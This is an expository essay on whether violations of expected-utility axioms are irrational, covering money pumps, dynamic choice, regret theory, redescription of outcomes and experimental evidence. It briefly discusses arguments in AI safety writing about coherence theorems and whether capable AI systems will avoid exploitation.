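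If the candidate's preferences stay the same when every contract becomes slightly more valuable, a longer series can make him pay over $1,000,000 for A.

The candidate might say that he did nothing wrong, since paying $20 was his best option given what he would do later. Gustafsson agrees about the payment but faults the candidate's cyclic preferences, because they prevent him from carrying out the plan of refusing every offer, which would cost him nothing.

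### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that cyclical preferences are irrational depends on six assumptions:

1. A rational person uses backward induction, at least until they have made an irrational choice.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could keep for free.
3. If you prefer one thing to another, there is some price, perhaps a tiny one, that you would pay to get it.
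4. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there.
5. The series of offers is possible.
6. If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.

These assumptions count only against strict cycles, but transitivity also rules out the preferences of the coffee drinker who was indifferent between neighbouring amounts of sugar and preferred no sugar to the largest amount. She wouldn't pay to swap one cup for its neighbour. Gustafsson's solution is to offer her gambles. Suppose someone draws one of three cards, and she gets a plain, medium or sweet cup:

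| Gamble | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | sweet | medium | plain |
| G | medium | plain | sweet |
| H | plain | sweet | medium |

She is indifferent between the results of F and G on the first two cards, and on the third she prefers F's result. So she should prefer F to G. By the same reasoning she should prefer G to H and H to F. These preferences form a strict cycle, which the dean can exploit.

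She could reply that all three gambles give her the same chance of each cup, so she doesn't care which she gets. But she would then have to deny that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as good on every card and better on one.

### Paying to remove an option

A similar series of offers works against people who violate independence, such as the woman who refused her friend's information. She follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and her utilities are still 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

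She will draw one of 100 tickets. On 89 of them she receives $1 million. On the other 11 she has to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Her view of that choice depends on when she considers it:

| | Take the million | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
| On reaching the choice | 1 | about 1.65 |

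Before the draw, her two plans amount to the second Allais choice, between a certain million and a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing. She therefore wants to take the million. But if she reaches the choice, she will take the gamble, just as she would have if she had heard that the winning ticket was among the first eleven.

She can foresee this, so if someone offers beforehand to remove the gamble for a fee, she will accept as long as the fee lowers her utility by less than 0.0099. If her utility rises evenly between nothing and $1 million, she will pay up to $9,900. She then receives $1 million minus the fee whichever ticket she draws, although she could have had the full $1 million by declining the gamble when it came.

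Gustafsson's pump against this kind of violation has the same structure and needs only the six assumptions above.

Some people with the Allais preferences would avoid this loss, because they would still prefer the certain million when they reached the choice. But suppose the 89 tickets pay nothing. Before the draw, such a person wants to take the gamble, because they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. On reaching the choice, they would take the million instead. So they will pay beforehand to commit themselves to the gamble.

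### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond reached similar conclusions without an exploiter. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) he considered decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever a person makes a choice or chance intervenes. He asked what a rule for choosing in such trees must be like if it always finds at least one option acceptable and meets three conditions:

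- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: at any point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree.

The woman's preferences cannot meet all three. Consistency requires her to take the gamble if she reaches the choice, because she would take it if that choice were the whole problem. In a second tree, she decides everything before the draw. The same consequences are available, so consequentialism requires her to choose the gamble there too, but in that tree she prefers the certain million.

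Maurice's cycle fails in the same way. Suppose that, under the rule, staying home is acceptable when he can choose from home, Rome and mountaineering. If the choice is split into two stages, he first either takes Rome or moves on to a choice between home and mountaineering. At the second stage he would choose mountaineering, so he never ends up at home. By consequentialism, home cannot be acceptable in the three-way choice either. Parallel arguments exclude Rome and mountaineering, so none of the three options is acceptable.

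From these conditions Hammond derived complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility theory. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates the argument in terms of foreseeable mistakes. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly more. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that preferences can prevent all such mistakes in every finite decision tree only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

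Completeness requires almost no further assumption in Hammond's framework. If someone would regret neither of two options, Hammond counts them as indifferent, so the framework has no room for a person who cannot compare the two. The other results depend on more contentious conditions. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, found that independence and a transitive ordering are supported by different requirements on sequences of choices. A critic can therefore reject the case for independence without rejecting the case for transitivity.

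### Keeping to a plan

The woman can apparently avoid the fee just by deciding before the draw to take the million and then taking it. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice and discusses Hammond's argument at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person picks the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out, even if a different choice would look better to someone who considered only what lay ahead.

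Hammond's result is that people who carry out their plans and ignore whatever can no longer happen must satisfy independence. The blog post *On The Independence Axiom* points out that this does not mean people who violate independence will lose money, because they can carry out their plans without ignoring what can no longer happen.

Gustafsson replies that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. If the woman still prefers the gamble when she reaches the choice, then taking the million means acting against her all-things-considered preference, which he thinks is irrational. If making the plan changed her preference, then she escaped the pump by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. She might instead say that the plan leaves her unable to gamble, but then she is relying on an option to bind herself that the original problem didn't include, and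 an exploiter could charge her for it.

Alternatively, she may care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson asks why she should. Her reason for making the plan was the risk she faced before the draw, and that risk is over.

*On The Independence Axiom* would imply that the woman's real preferences are about the whole course of events. On this view she never prefers to gamble, because she always prefers the best overall plan, and the number 1.65 describes only what she would want if she had faced the choice without any earlier events. This position is coherent and suits the woman much better than the job candidate. She has a best plan, worth 1 by her own ranking. The candidate can resolve to keep A, but he would prefer a plan that got him C, and he would prefer a plan that got him B to that one. Sticking to a plan can save him $20, but it doesn't settle which contract he should aim for.

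### Counting risks that have passed

The economist Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends people who violate independence in a related way. In his view, a risk that someone has already borne can still matter to what they should do next, even if it came to nothing. So when the woman reaches the choice, she should still evaluate her options as parts of the original draw. Taking the million is still worth 1 and gambling is still worth 0.9901, so she takes the million, as she prefers, and doesn't pay the fee.

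The drawback of this solution is that her choice depends on things that can no longer happen. Suppose again that the 89 tickets pay nothing. As part of the whole draw, taking the million is worth 0.0121 and gambling is worth 0.02, so she should gamble. In both versions she has drawn one of the same 11 tickets and has the same two options. Yet she takes the million in one and gambles in the other, because the 89 tickets she didn't draw would have paid different amounts.

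Gustafsson's fourth assumption and Hammond's consistency condition both rule this out. In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2020), the economist Brian Hill uses "consequentialism" for the idea that a person should ignore the history of the tree. That idea is closer to Hammond's consistency than to what Hammond calls consequentialism.

Much of the dispute about independence is over whether outcomes that were possible earlier in a decision tree should affect later choices. People who reject independence think the value of one part of a gamble can depend on what would happen in the other parts. Asking them to ignore the other parts once the draw is over differs from asking them to accept independence, though the two may look alike. The other tickets are real possibilities until the draw, so it makes sense for a cautious person to consider them together, but afterwards they are no longer possible.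 Someone can find it reasonable to want a guarantee for the whole draw and still find it odd to turn down a gamble because of a guarantee that has already served its purpose.

Machina's proposal is also hard to apply in practice. People run risks all their lives, and someone who followed it strictly would need to know which past risks belong to the same gamble as today's choice.

### Accepting the cost

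The woman can also just pay the fee. Buchak's answer about free information suggests how the woman might justify this. Before the draw, her later gamble carries a 1% chance of leaving her with nothing, and the fee protects her from that risk, much as insurance would.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally said that people who predict their later choices and plan around them are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that this is wrong on the usual definition of a money pump, and the author accepted the correction. Such people never make a plan that they later abandon, but they can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

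How bad this is depends partly on the size of the loss. The woman gives up less than 1% of the difference the million makes to her, whereas the right series of offers can ruin the candidate. But the insurance comparison hides a weakness in her explanation. Unlike someone who insures a house against fire, she is protecting herself from a choice that she will make by the standards she now accepts. She did the same when she refused her friend's information.

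### Options that a person cannot compare

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which they take to prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which a utility function can represent preferences, and isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are not theorems in his sense, because they need substantive assumptions like the six above.

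Thornley mainly doubts the argument for completeness. That argument applies to the person described earlier, who could not say whether an adventurous career was better than a secure job paying $40,000, or than the same job paying $41,000. Suppose she has the job at $41,000. She might swap it for the adventurous career, and then swap that for the job at $40,000, since neither swap goes against her preferences. She would then have lost $1,000 a year for nothing.

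But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the job at $41,000, she would refuse it at $40,000 and keep the adventurous career. He argues that this policy protects her from every pump of this kind and never requires her to act against a preference, if she knows the offers in advance and her strict preferences are transitive.

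Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers in which a person like her must pay at the first step. The argument requires that she be free, at the last step, to pick something worse than an option she has just turned down, which Thornley's policy forbids. Gustafsson would answer that if she prefers neither of the two final options to the other, it cannot be irrational to take either, whatever she turned down earlier. He may be right, but then it isn't irrational to follow Thornley's policy either, and a person who follows it loses nothing.

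One critic answered Thornley with a short theorem of the kind he had said did not exist. Under this theorem, an agent's preferences contain no cycle if it puts a price on every swap and never pays overall for a series of swaps that returns it to its starting point. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but noted that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility theory requires much more. The same critic thought Thornley was reading informal summaries too strictly, since people who mention a theorem in passing rarely list all its conditions, and others had already questioned completeness. Another critic granted that an agent with one gap in its preferences could avoid dominated strategies, but thought it would behave almost exactly like one that maximises expected utility. Thornley answered that an agent could have many gaps, and might then behave quite differently.

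Thornley seems to be right about what the theorems establish. But his policy gives little help to people whose violations don't involve gaps. If the job candidate followed it, he would refuse C at the dean's third offer, because C is worse than the B he had just turned down. He would keep A for free, but he prefers C to A, so he would be acting against his preference and need McClennen's defence. The woman's fee doesn't depend on a gap either.

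### Offers that nobody is likely to make

Deans do not usually deal in contracts like this, and few people will ever face the woman's draw. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant. His sixth assumption reflects the idea that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck, such as never meeting an exploiter.

A case with infinitely many offers poses some difficulty for this idea. Someone offers you a little money, then a little more, and so on without end. You can stop whenever you like and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return it all and pay a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by accepting one more offer. Gustafsson argues that this does not make an ordinary preference for more money exploitable. If rationality required you to accept every offer, you would foresee the fee and refuse the first one. But he concedes that whatever you do, you forgo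 a sure gain. He therefore counts only paying for what you could have kept as a sign of irrationality, and treats giving an exploiter something for nothing as a separate worry.

So an unusual situation can force losses of one kind on people whose preferences are sensible, and Gustafsson needs a reason to treat the other kind differently. The most promising reason is that the offers expose a conflict already in the preferences. Two of the candidate's preferences, for A over B and for B over C, together support A over C, while the third supports C over A. If that conflict is a defect, it is a defect even if the dean never calls. But then the defect does not consist in losing money, and someone who sees nothing wrong with Maurice's three preferences can ask why a conflict that never makes him lose anything should count against them.

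If instead the loss itself is the reason to avoid a violation, its probability matters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 has an expected cost of $0.00002, and Maurice could sensibly accept that risk to keep a preference he cares about.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, takes this second approach to AI systems. He asks whether developers' efforts to make very capable systems will also make them satisfy the axioms. He notes that no one has a true money pump against violations of continuity. A system violates continuity if it would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however small the chance, but it gets a lower risk of disaster in return for the penny.

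Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every pump that does exist. Immunity to a hypothetical exploiter has no benefit. A real exploiter would have to know the system's preferences and control the things it wants, and could often cheat the system more easily by lying. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can make a board's preferences cyclic even if every member's are transitive.

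Immunity to money pumps also has drawbacks. The effort of satisfying the axioms could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better, and maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if a system describes the world in enough detail. A system with cyclical preferences may even have a reason not to build a successor that lacks such preferences. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its successor prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to get A rather than C, although the original system prefers C.

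Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in the situations they meet most often and where someone is likely to exploit them.

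## Whether violations disappear when outcomes are described more fully

The job candidate in the dean's money pump pays $60 to end up with contract A, which he had at the start. But suppose he minds having turned down the higher salary of contract C, so that A is worth less to him after C has been offered. Then his final outcome differs from the one he started with, and it is no longer obvious that his preferences are cyclic.

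Redescription means describing outcomes in more detail, for example by including regret, so that an apparent violation disappears. Standard theory allows this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors treat any fact about a person's situation that matters to her as part of a consequence.

### A cycle produced by regret

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed regret theory in the early 1980s. In this theory, a person choosing between two options compares what she would get from one with what she would have got from the other in each possible state of the world. Large differences count disproportionately, so missing out by 2 is more than twice as bad as missing out by 1.

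Take three options and three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose she squares each difference between what she gets and what she gave up, and counts the result as negative where she would have done better with the other option. Then the comparisons are:

- A over B: −1 − 1 + 4 = 2
- B over C: −1 + 4 − 1 = 2
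- C over A: 4 − 1 − 1 = 2

She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although each option gives her a one-third chance of 1, of 2 and of 3. She therefore violates both transitivity and Harsanyi's postulate that lotteries with the same prizes and the same probabilities are equally good. Without the squaring, the differences in each comparison would add up to zero and she would be indifferent.

Regret theory needs a further rule for choices among three or more options. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, proposed a version in which a person with cyclical preferences between pairs does not cycle forever, and nobody can money-pump her into bankruptcy. This is a weaker guarantee than never losing anything. In this case, she might add up her regrets about both of the options she gives up. A scores 2 against B and −2 against C, for a total of zero. B and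 C also total zero, so she can take any of the three.

### What happens to option A

The cycle disappears if the outcome includes regret. When she chooses A over C and state 1 occurs, she gets "1, having given up 3". If she chooses A over B instead, she gets "1, having given up 2" in that state.

| Choice | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A instead of B | 1, having given up 2 | 2, having given up 3 | 3, having given up 1 |
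| A instead of C | 1, having given up 3 | 2, having given up 1 | 3, having given up 2 |

The two rows have no outcome in common, so A is now two different options. The same is true of B and C. Her three preferences now relate six different options, so they cannot form a cycle. They also fit expected utility. If each outcome's utility is its squared difference, with the sign as before, the first row has an expected utility of 2/3 and the second −2/3.

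This implies that she ranks taking A when B is the only alternative above taking A when C is the only alternative. Nobody could ever offer her a choice between these, because each requires a different set of alternatives. Someone who thinks preferences are judgements can still say that she considers the first better. But an economist who identifies preference with choice has no possible choice from which to infer her preference, so completeness, which seemed automatic on that view, fails.

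Redescription also removes the main practical benefit of transitivity. If a car becomes a different option whenever it is compared with a different car, a buyer cannot use the result of one comparison in the next.

### Regret in the Allais choices

The usual redescription of the Allais choices concerns the one ticket on which gamble C pays nothing while D would have paid a million. Someone who chose C and drew that ticket has turned down a certain fortune, and may feel much worse than someone who simply won nothing. Let this outcome be worse than plain nothing by an amount d, and keep the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Then

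C is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01d = 1.09 − 0.01d, and D is worth 1.

She prefers D if d is greater than 9. Her regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as the difference a million dollars makes to her, which is hard to believe. But if $5 million is worth 1.2, d only has to exceed 1, and she still prefers A to B because 0.12 is more than 0.11. The explanation is therefore much more plausible for people who would get little extra from the larger prize.

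Regret of the kind in the table above, which compares the payoffs in the same state, cannot produce the Allais pattern when all four gambles depend on the same 100 tickets. On ticket 1, A pays nothing and B pays a million, and the same is true of C and D. But the two choices differ in how much she will know afterwards. If she chooses A, wins nothing and never learns her ticket number, there is only a 1 in 90 chance that B would have paid her anything. If she chooses C and wins nothing, she is sure that D would have paid. So one could test whether this kind of regret explains her preferences by promising to reveal the ticket in both choices. If she kept both preferences, she would need some other reason for them, perhaps that she values a guarantee.

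### When the menu changes the option

The economist Amartya Sen gave examples that don't involve regret. In one, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the bowl. He would have taken one if there had been two. Someone who records only what he takes will think him inconsistent, since he seems to prefer nothing to an apple until a second apple appears. That record omits the fact that it is rude to take the last apple but not to take one of two.

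In another of Sen's cases, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would have learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

Good manners can also produce a cycle. A guest takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, he takes the small one to avoid grabbing the better piece of fruit. Few people would call him irrational, and he would himself describe the option he turned down as "grabbing the better piece" rather than just "having a large apple".

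Maurice's preferences have much the same structure, because staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down the mountains. His ranking could therefore be:

1. Home, when mountaineering was not on offer
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

There is no cycle in this list, and it tells his friend what to book. All three holidays are available, so staying at home would mean turning down the mountains, and Rome comes out on top. (This assumes that he can turn down the mountains for Rome without feeling like a coward.)

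Broome also relies on fuller descriptions when he says that an option's desirability does not depend on its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that if the context of a choice affects how a person sees an option, the option's description should include that context.

### If every difference counts

Redescription can explain away any violation, a problem the philosopher James Dreier pressed in the 1990s. Any set of choices between pairs, however erratic, can be freed of cycles by labeling each option with the alternative it was paired with. As with the six options in the regret example, no option then appears in two comparisons. If any difference may be included in the outcomes, no choices can violate the axioms, so satisfying them is no achievement.

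Independence is just as easy to save. Suppose the man considering the start-up follows Buchak's rule and values that job at 3.10. We can assign a utility of 3.10 to each of its results, from failure to amazing success, when it comes from the start-up. The expected utility is then 3.10. The same trick works for any ranking that gives each gamble a single number, but it implies that the man does not care whether the start-up fails.

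Buchak points out that unlimited redescription also makes it impossible to infer what a person believes. Suppose a woman values a bet on heads at 0.5 and assigns losing a utility of 0. She may assign heads a probability of 1/2 and winning a utility of 1. But if "winning on heads" can have its own utility, she might instead assign heads a probability of 1/4 and winning on heads a utility of 2. If outcomes are as detailed as possible and nothing outside the theory limits their utilities, her preferences are compatible with any probabilities.

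Very detailed outcomes are also a problem for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that any mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery. If "a million that was certain" is an outcome, the theorem requires a lottery that gives someone a 50% chance of it, which is contradictory because a million she had only a 50% chance of winning was not certain.

Critics and defenders of the axioms both need a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. A critic who presents Maurice's cycle as a counterexample to transitivity has to explain why home counts as the same option each time, and a defender who uses a money pump has to explain why the candidate's final contract counts as the one he started with.

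### Broome's rule

Broome treats two outcomes as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If rationality requires indifference between them, they count as the same outcome, whatever the person feels.

Under this rule, the hospital official who wants to toss a coin for the kidney does not violate independence, because it is reasonable to prefer that Ann receive it after a fair toss rather than without one. But suppose a gambler's choices satisfy the axioms only if he values a dollar won on an even-numbered ticket more than one won on an odd-numbered ticket. If he has no reason to care about the number, the rule treats the two dollars as the same outcome, and his choices violate an axiom.

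Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. If it is rational for him to mind staying at home more for that reason, his preferences do not form a cycle; otherwise they do. Transitivity does not settle whether it is rational, so two people who fully accept transitivity may still disagree about whether Maurice violates it.

Critics object that Broome's rule brings substantive judgements about value into a formal theory. Defenders of the axioms said that the axioms restrict how a person's preferences fit together but not what her ends are. Under Broome's rule, nobody can apply the axioms without first deciding which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. The rule also uses the idea of a rational preference to define the outcomes, so the axioms cannot fully explain what makes preferences rational. Broome accepts this and uses it against philosophers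 in the tradition of David Hume who think that rationality requires only consistency among preferences. In his view, even a requirement of consistency rules nothing out unless we accept that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

This seems right, but it makes it much harder to claim that the axioms are binding whatever a person values. Someone told that she has violated transitivity can answer that her critic has failed to see what she cares about, and the axioms don't settle who is right.

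A more deferential rule would treat outcomes as different whenever the person choosing cares about the difference. This respects her ends, and some choices can still count as violations if other evidence shows what she cares about. For example, a guest who attributes his choice of apple to good manners but grabs the largest slice of cake has not explained that choice. However, under this rule the gambler's choices would not count as violations, provided he sincerely prefers even numbers.

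The blog post *Localism in decision theory* defends a more permissive position than Broome's. It uses "localism" for the view that utility may depend only on local features of outcomes, which would rule out any basic desire for risk, fairness or integrity. The post argues that such desires are not irrational and that utilities could reflect some of them without reflecting everything. This leaves open which features to allow, and allowing too many brings back the triviality problem.

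### Pettigrew's defence of expected utility

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a systematic way to redescribe outcomes for people who follow Buchak's rule. He argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can.

Buchak had argued that any such attempt would either leave too much open, as in the bet on heads, or contradict itself. Consider a gamble with results worth 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(p) = p², the results get weights of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16, and the gamble is worth 4.14. To turn this into an expected utility, we can multiply each result's utility by its weight and divide by its probability. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their expected value is also 4.14.

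The contradiction appears when two results are equally good. If we split the middle result into two, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and each still worth 5, either can come first when we rank the results from worst to best. The more probable one gets a new utility of 6 in one order and 5 in the other. Pettigrew avoids this by treating equally good results together, so both get 5.5. Buchak agrees that this works and calls it ingenious.

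Her remaining objection concerns what the new numbers mean. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 3 or 5 from all the original utilities should change nothing of substance:

| | Worst result | Middle result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Redescribed | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original utilities minus 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Redescribed | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
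| Original utilities minus 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Redescribed | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three versions represent the same preferences between gambles. But the best result's redescribed utility ranks lowest in the first version, in the middle in the second, and highest in the third, so these utilities cannot show how the person ranks the results. Buchak argues that they mix how much someone values a result with how much weight they give to worse cases, two attitudes that her own theory keeps separate.

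The objection is convincing if these utilities are meant to show what a person wants, but it does not show that Pettigrew's representation is mathematically wrong. Pettigrew and his critic also agree about which preferences between ordinary gambles are rational, so they would judge a woman with the Allais preferences the same way. They disagree about whether to describe her as maximising expected utility.

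Buchak also cannot object to detail in itself, because her own rule applies only to fully described final outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg had already criticized her on this point, and their *No escape from Allais* (2019) raises technical and philosophical objections to both of her replies.

Showing that someone can count as an expected utility maximiser does not show that people ought to be one. Pettigrew argues for that separately, treating the value a person gives an option as an estimate of how good it will turn out to be. Buchak illustrates this argument with a fair coin. A bet on heads yields 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, a bet on tails yields the reverse, and not betting yields 50 for certain. Someone who maximises expected utility values all three options at 50. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values each bet at only 25.

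Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The first person's squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000, and the second person's to 75² + 25² = 6,250. The second person's estimates are therefore certain to be less accurate overall.

Buchak replies that the second person loses nothing, because she will choose not to bet, and no other option is sure to be better. Buchak also argues that the value of an option measures how well it serves a person's aims and is not an estimate. On her view, someone who cares more about bad results has reason to care more about errors concerning them. She concedes that people who follow her rule cannot be trying to estimate values accurately in Pettigrew's sense.

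The result also depends on squaring the errors. If we add the errors without squaring them, both people are off by 100, however the coin lands. Pettigrew would have to defend the squared measure to someone who does not already accept expected utility, and then explain why a guide to choice should aim at this kind of accuracy.

### Valuing chances and what might have been

In *Counterfactual desirability*, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a desirability to anything that might be true, to claims about what would have happened otherwise. One such claim is "I have nothing, but I would have had a million if I had chosen D". They show that people whose preferences depend on such claims, including people with the Allais preferences, can still maximise desirability. Stefánsson's doctoral thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, uses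 the same approach to make the paradoxes disappear.

This approach does not require anyone to feel regret. The hospital official may think it matters that Bob would have received the kidney if the coin had landed the other way, even if Bob never finds out.

Bradley and Stefánsson also allow chances to matter in their own right. On the orthodox view, a chance of winning is valuable only until the result is known. Someone who has won a million has no reason to care whether her chance had been 1% or 99%. They deny that rationality requires this indifference. In their framework, the desirability of a lottery is

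p₁V(x₁, given these chances) + p₂V(x₂, given these chances) + … ,

where V is the desirability of getting an outcome from a lottery with those particular chances. If the chances make no difference to V, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. If they do make a difference, a person can match her beliefs to the known chances and still violate independence between lotteries over ordinary prizes. The proposal avoids the mixture that Buchak complains of in Pettigrew's, because it lets a person value past chances directly. But unless something limits how V may vary with the chances, it leaves independence with very little to forbid.

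Whether a fuller description of outcomes fits someone depends on whether she still cares afterwards about the chances she faced. The coffee drinker who wanted a guaranteed cup may not care, once she is drinking it, whether she was always going to get it. If she doesn't, Buchak's account of her caution fits better. But the hospital official still cares after the operation whether the procedure was fair. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to receive the kidney, Buchak's rule gives a coin toss between them the same value as either outcome for certain, whatever the risk function. To permit a preference for the toss, even Buchak has to include it in the description of the outcome.

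## Whether people regard their own violations as mistakes

Psychologists and economists have studied what people who violate the axioms think of their own choices. They show participants that their choices conflict with an axiom and see whether they change them when given the chance.

Savage regarded his own violation as a mistake. In Paris in 1952, Allais presented him with choices like those between A and B and between C and D, and he gave the usual answers, which violate his sure-thing principle. Later he set the gambles out ticket by ticket and thought only about the first eleven tickets, where both choices are between a sure fortune and a 10/11 chance of one five times as large. He preferred the sure fortune, so he switched from A to B. He wrote, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error," in a passage that opens *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022).

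Savage was defending an axiom of his own, so his change of mind tells us little about anyone else.

### Arguments that work in both directions

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against several principles of decision theory, then discussed their choices with them for about half an hour. Most of the choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) notes that later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have swayed the executives.

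In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices with imaginary prizes, without any discussion. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who respected it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again, and violations were still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against independence more convincing, yet most chose as independence requires.

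Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people (41%) violated the sure-thing principle. These 60 then read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to respecting the principle. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to violating it, which left 61 violators in total.

The kind of violation also changed. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais defended and its opposite, for which the experimenters knew of no argument. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. People had mostly given up the opposite pattern, and some had adopted Allais's.

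If changing a choice after hearing an argument shows that the first choice was a mistake, then 32 people had violated the principle by mistake and 33 had obeyed it by mistake. It seems more likely that each argument draws attention to a consideration people find attractive, and that many had no settled view before hearing it.

### Showing people the same decision twice

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid presenting participants with arguments. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Because independence is hard to explain, they split it into six simpler axioms, each requiring that two ways of presenting a decision lead to the same choice. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another the same gamble with its overall probabilities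 worked out.

If a student chose differently on two such screens, she saw both choices side by side and had to say whether it made sense for them to differ. If she thought it didn't, she could change them. If her choices were intransitive, she could rank the options instead. The table gives violations as a share of those possible for students who attended both sessions.

| What the axiom concerns | First choices | End of second session |
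|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| The six simpler axioms together | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage and one-stage gambles | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Whether the investor turned down a safe option earlier | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent pairs that the experimenters mixed in as a check, so they were not just changing whatever appeared on the screen. Their choices in the two sessions also agreed slightly more often after revision than before (72% against 68%), as we would expect if they were moving towards settled preferences.

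The exception is the axiom in the last row of the table, whose violations did not become less common. It requires an investor to make the same later choice whether or not she has first turned down a safe investment. Some choices became more cautious after the safe option was gone and about as many became bolder, so no single reason seems to explain the violations.

Another of the six axioms bears on Machina's view that past risks can still matter. It requires the same choice whether or not the screen shows what could have happened earlier but did not. Violations of this axiom fell to 11% or less, so few of these students seem to have shared Machina's view once they thought about it.

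The fall in intransitive choices is weaker evidence than it looks that students regarded those choices as mistakes. Students read on the screen that the experimenters "could not figure out how to rank these" options, and were asked whether they would like to do so. Anyone who agreed typed in a ranking, which cannot contain a cycle, so a student who was content with her cycle could only refuse to rank. Before making any choices, the students had read about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices.

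When students explained why they had changed a choice, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, but a student whose wishes changed need not have made a mistake at first.

### Accepting an axiom before making the choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck first found out which axioms people want to follow. They presented each axiom to 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Subjects could let the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings.

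Some people will accept any rule an experimenter offers. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included control rules that reverse the axioms. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C would choose C over A. On average, subjects accepted an axiom 85% of the time and a reversed axiom about 10% of the time.

They then made 33 choices among lotteries, many taken from experiments that had produced violations. Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

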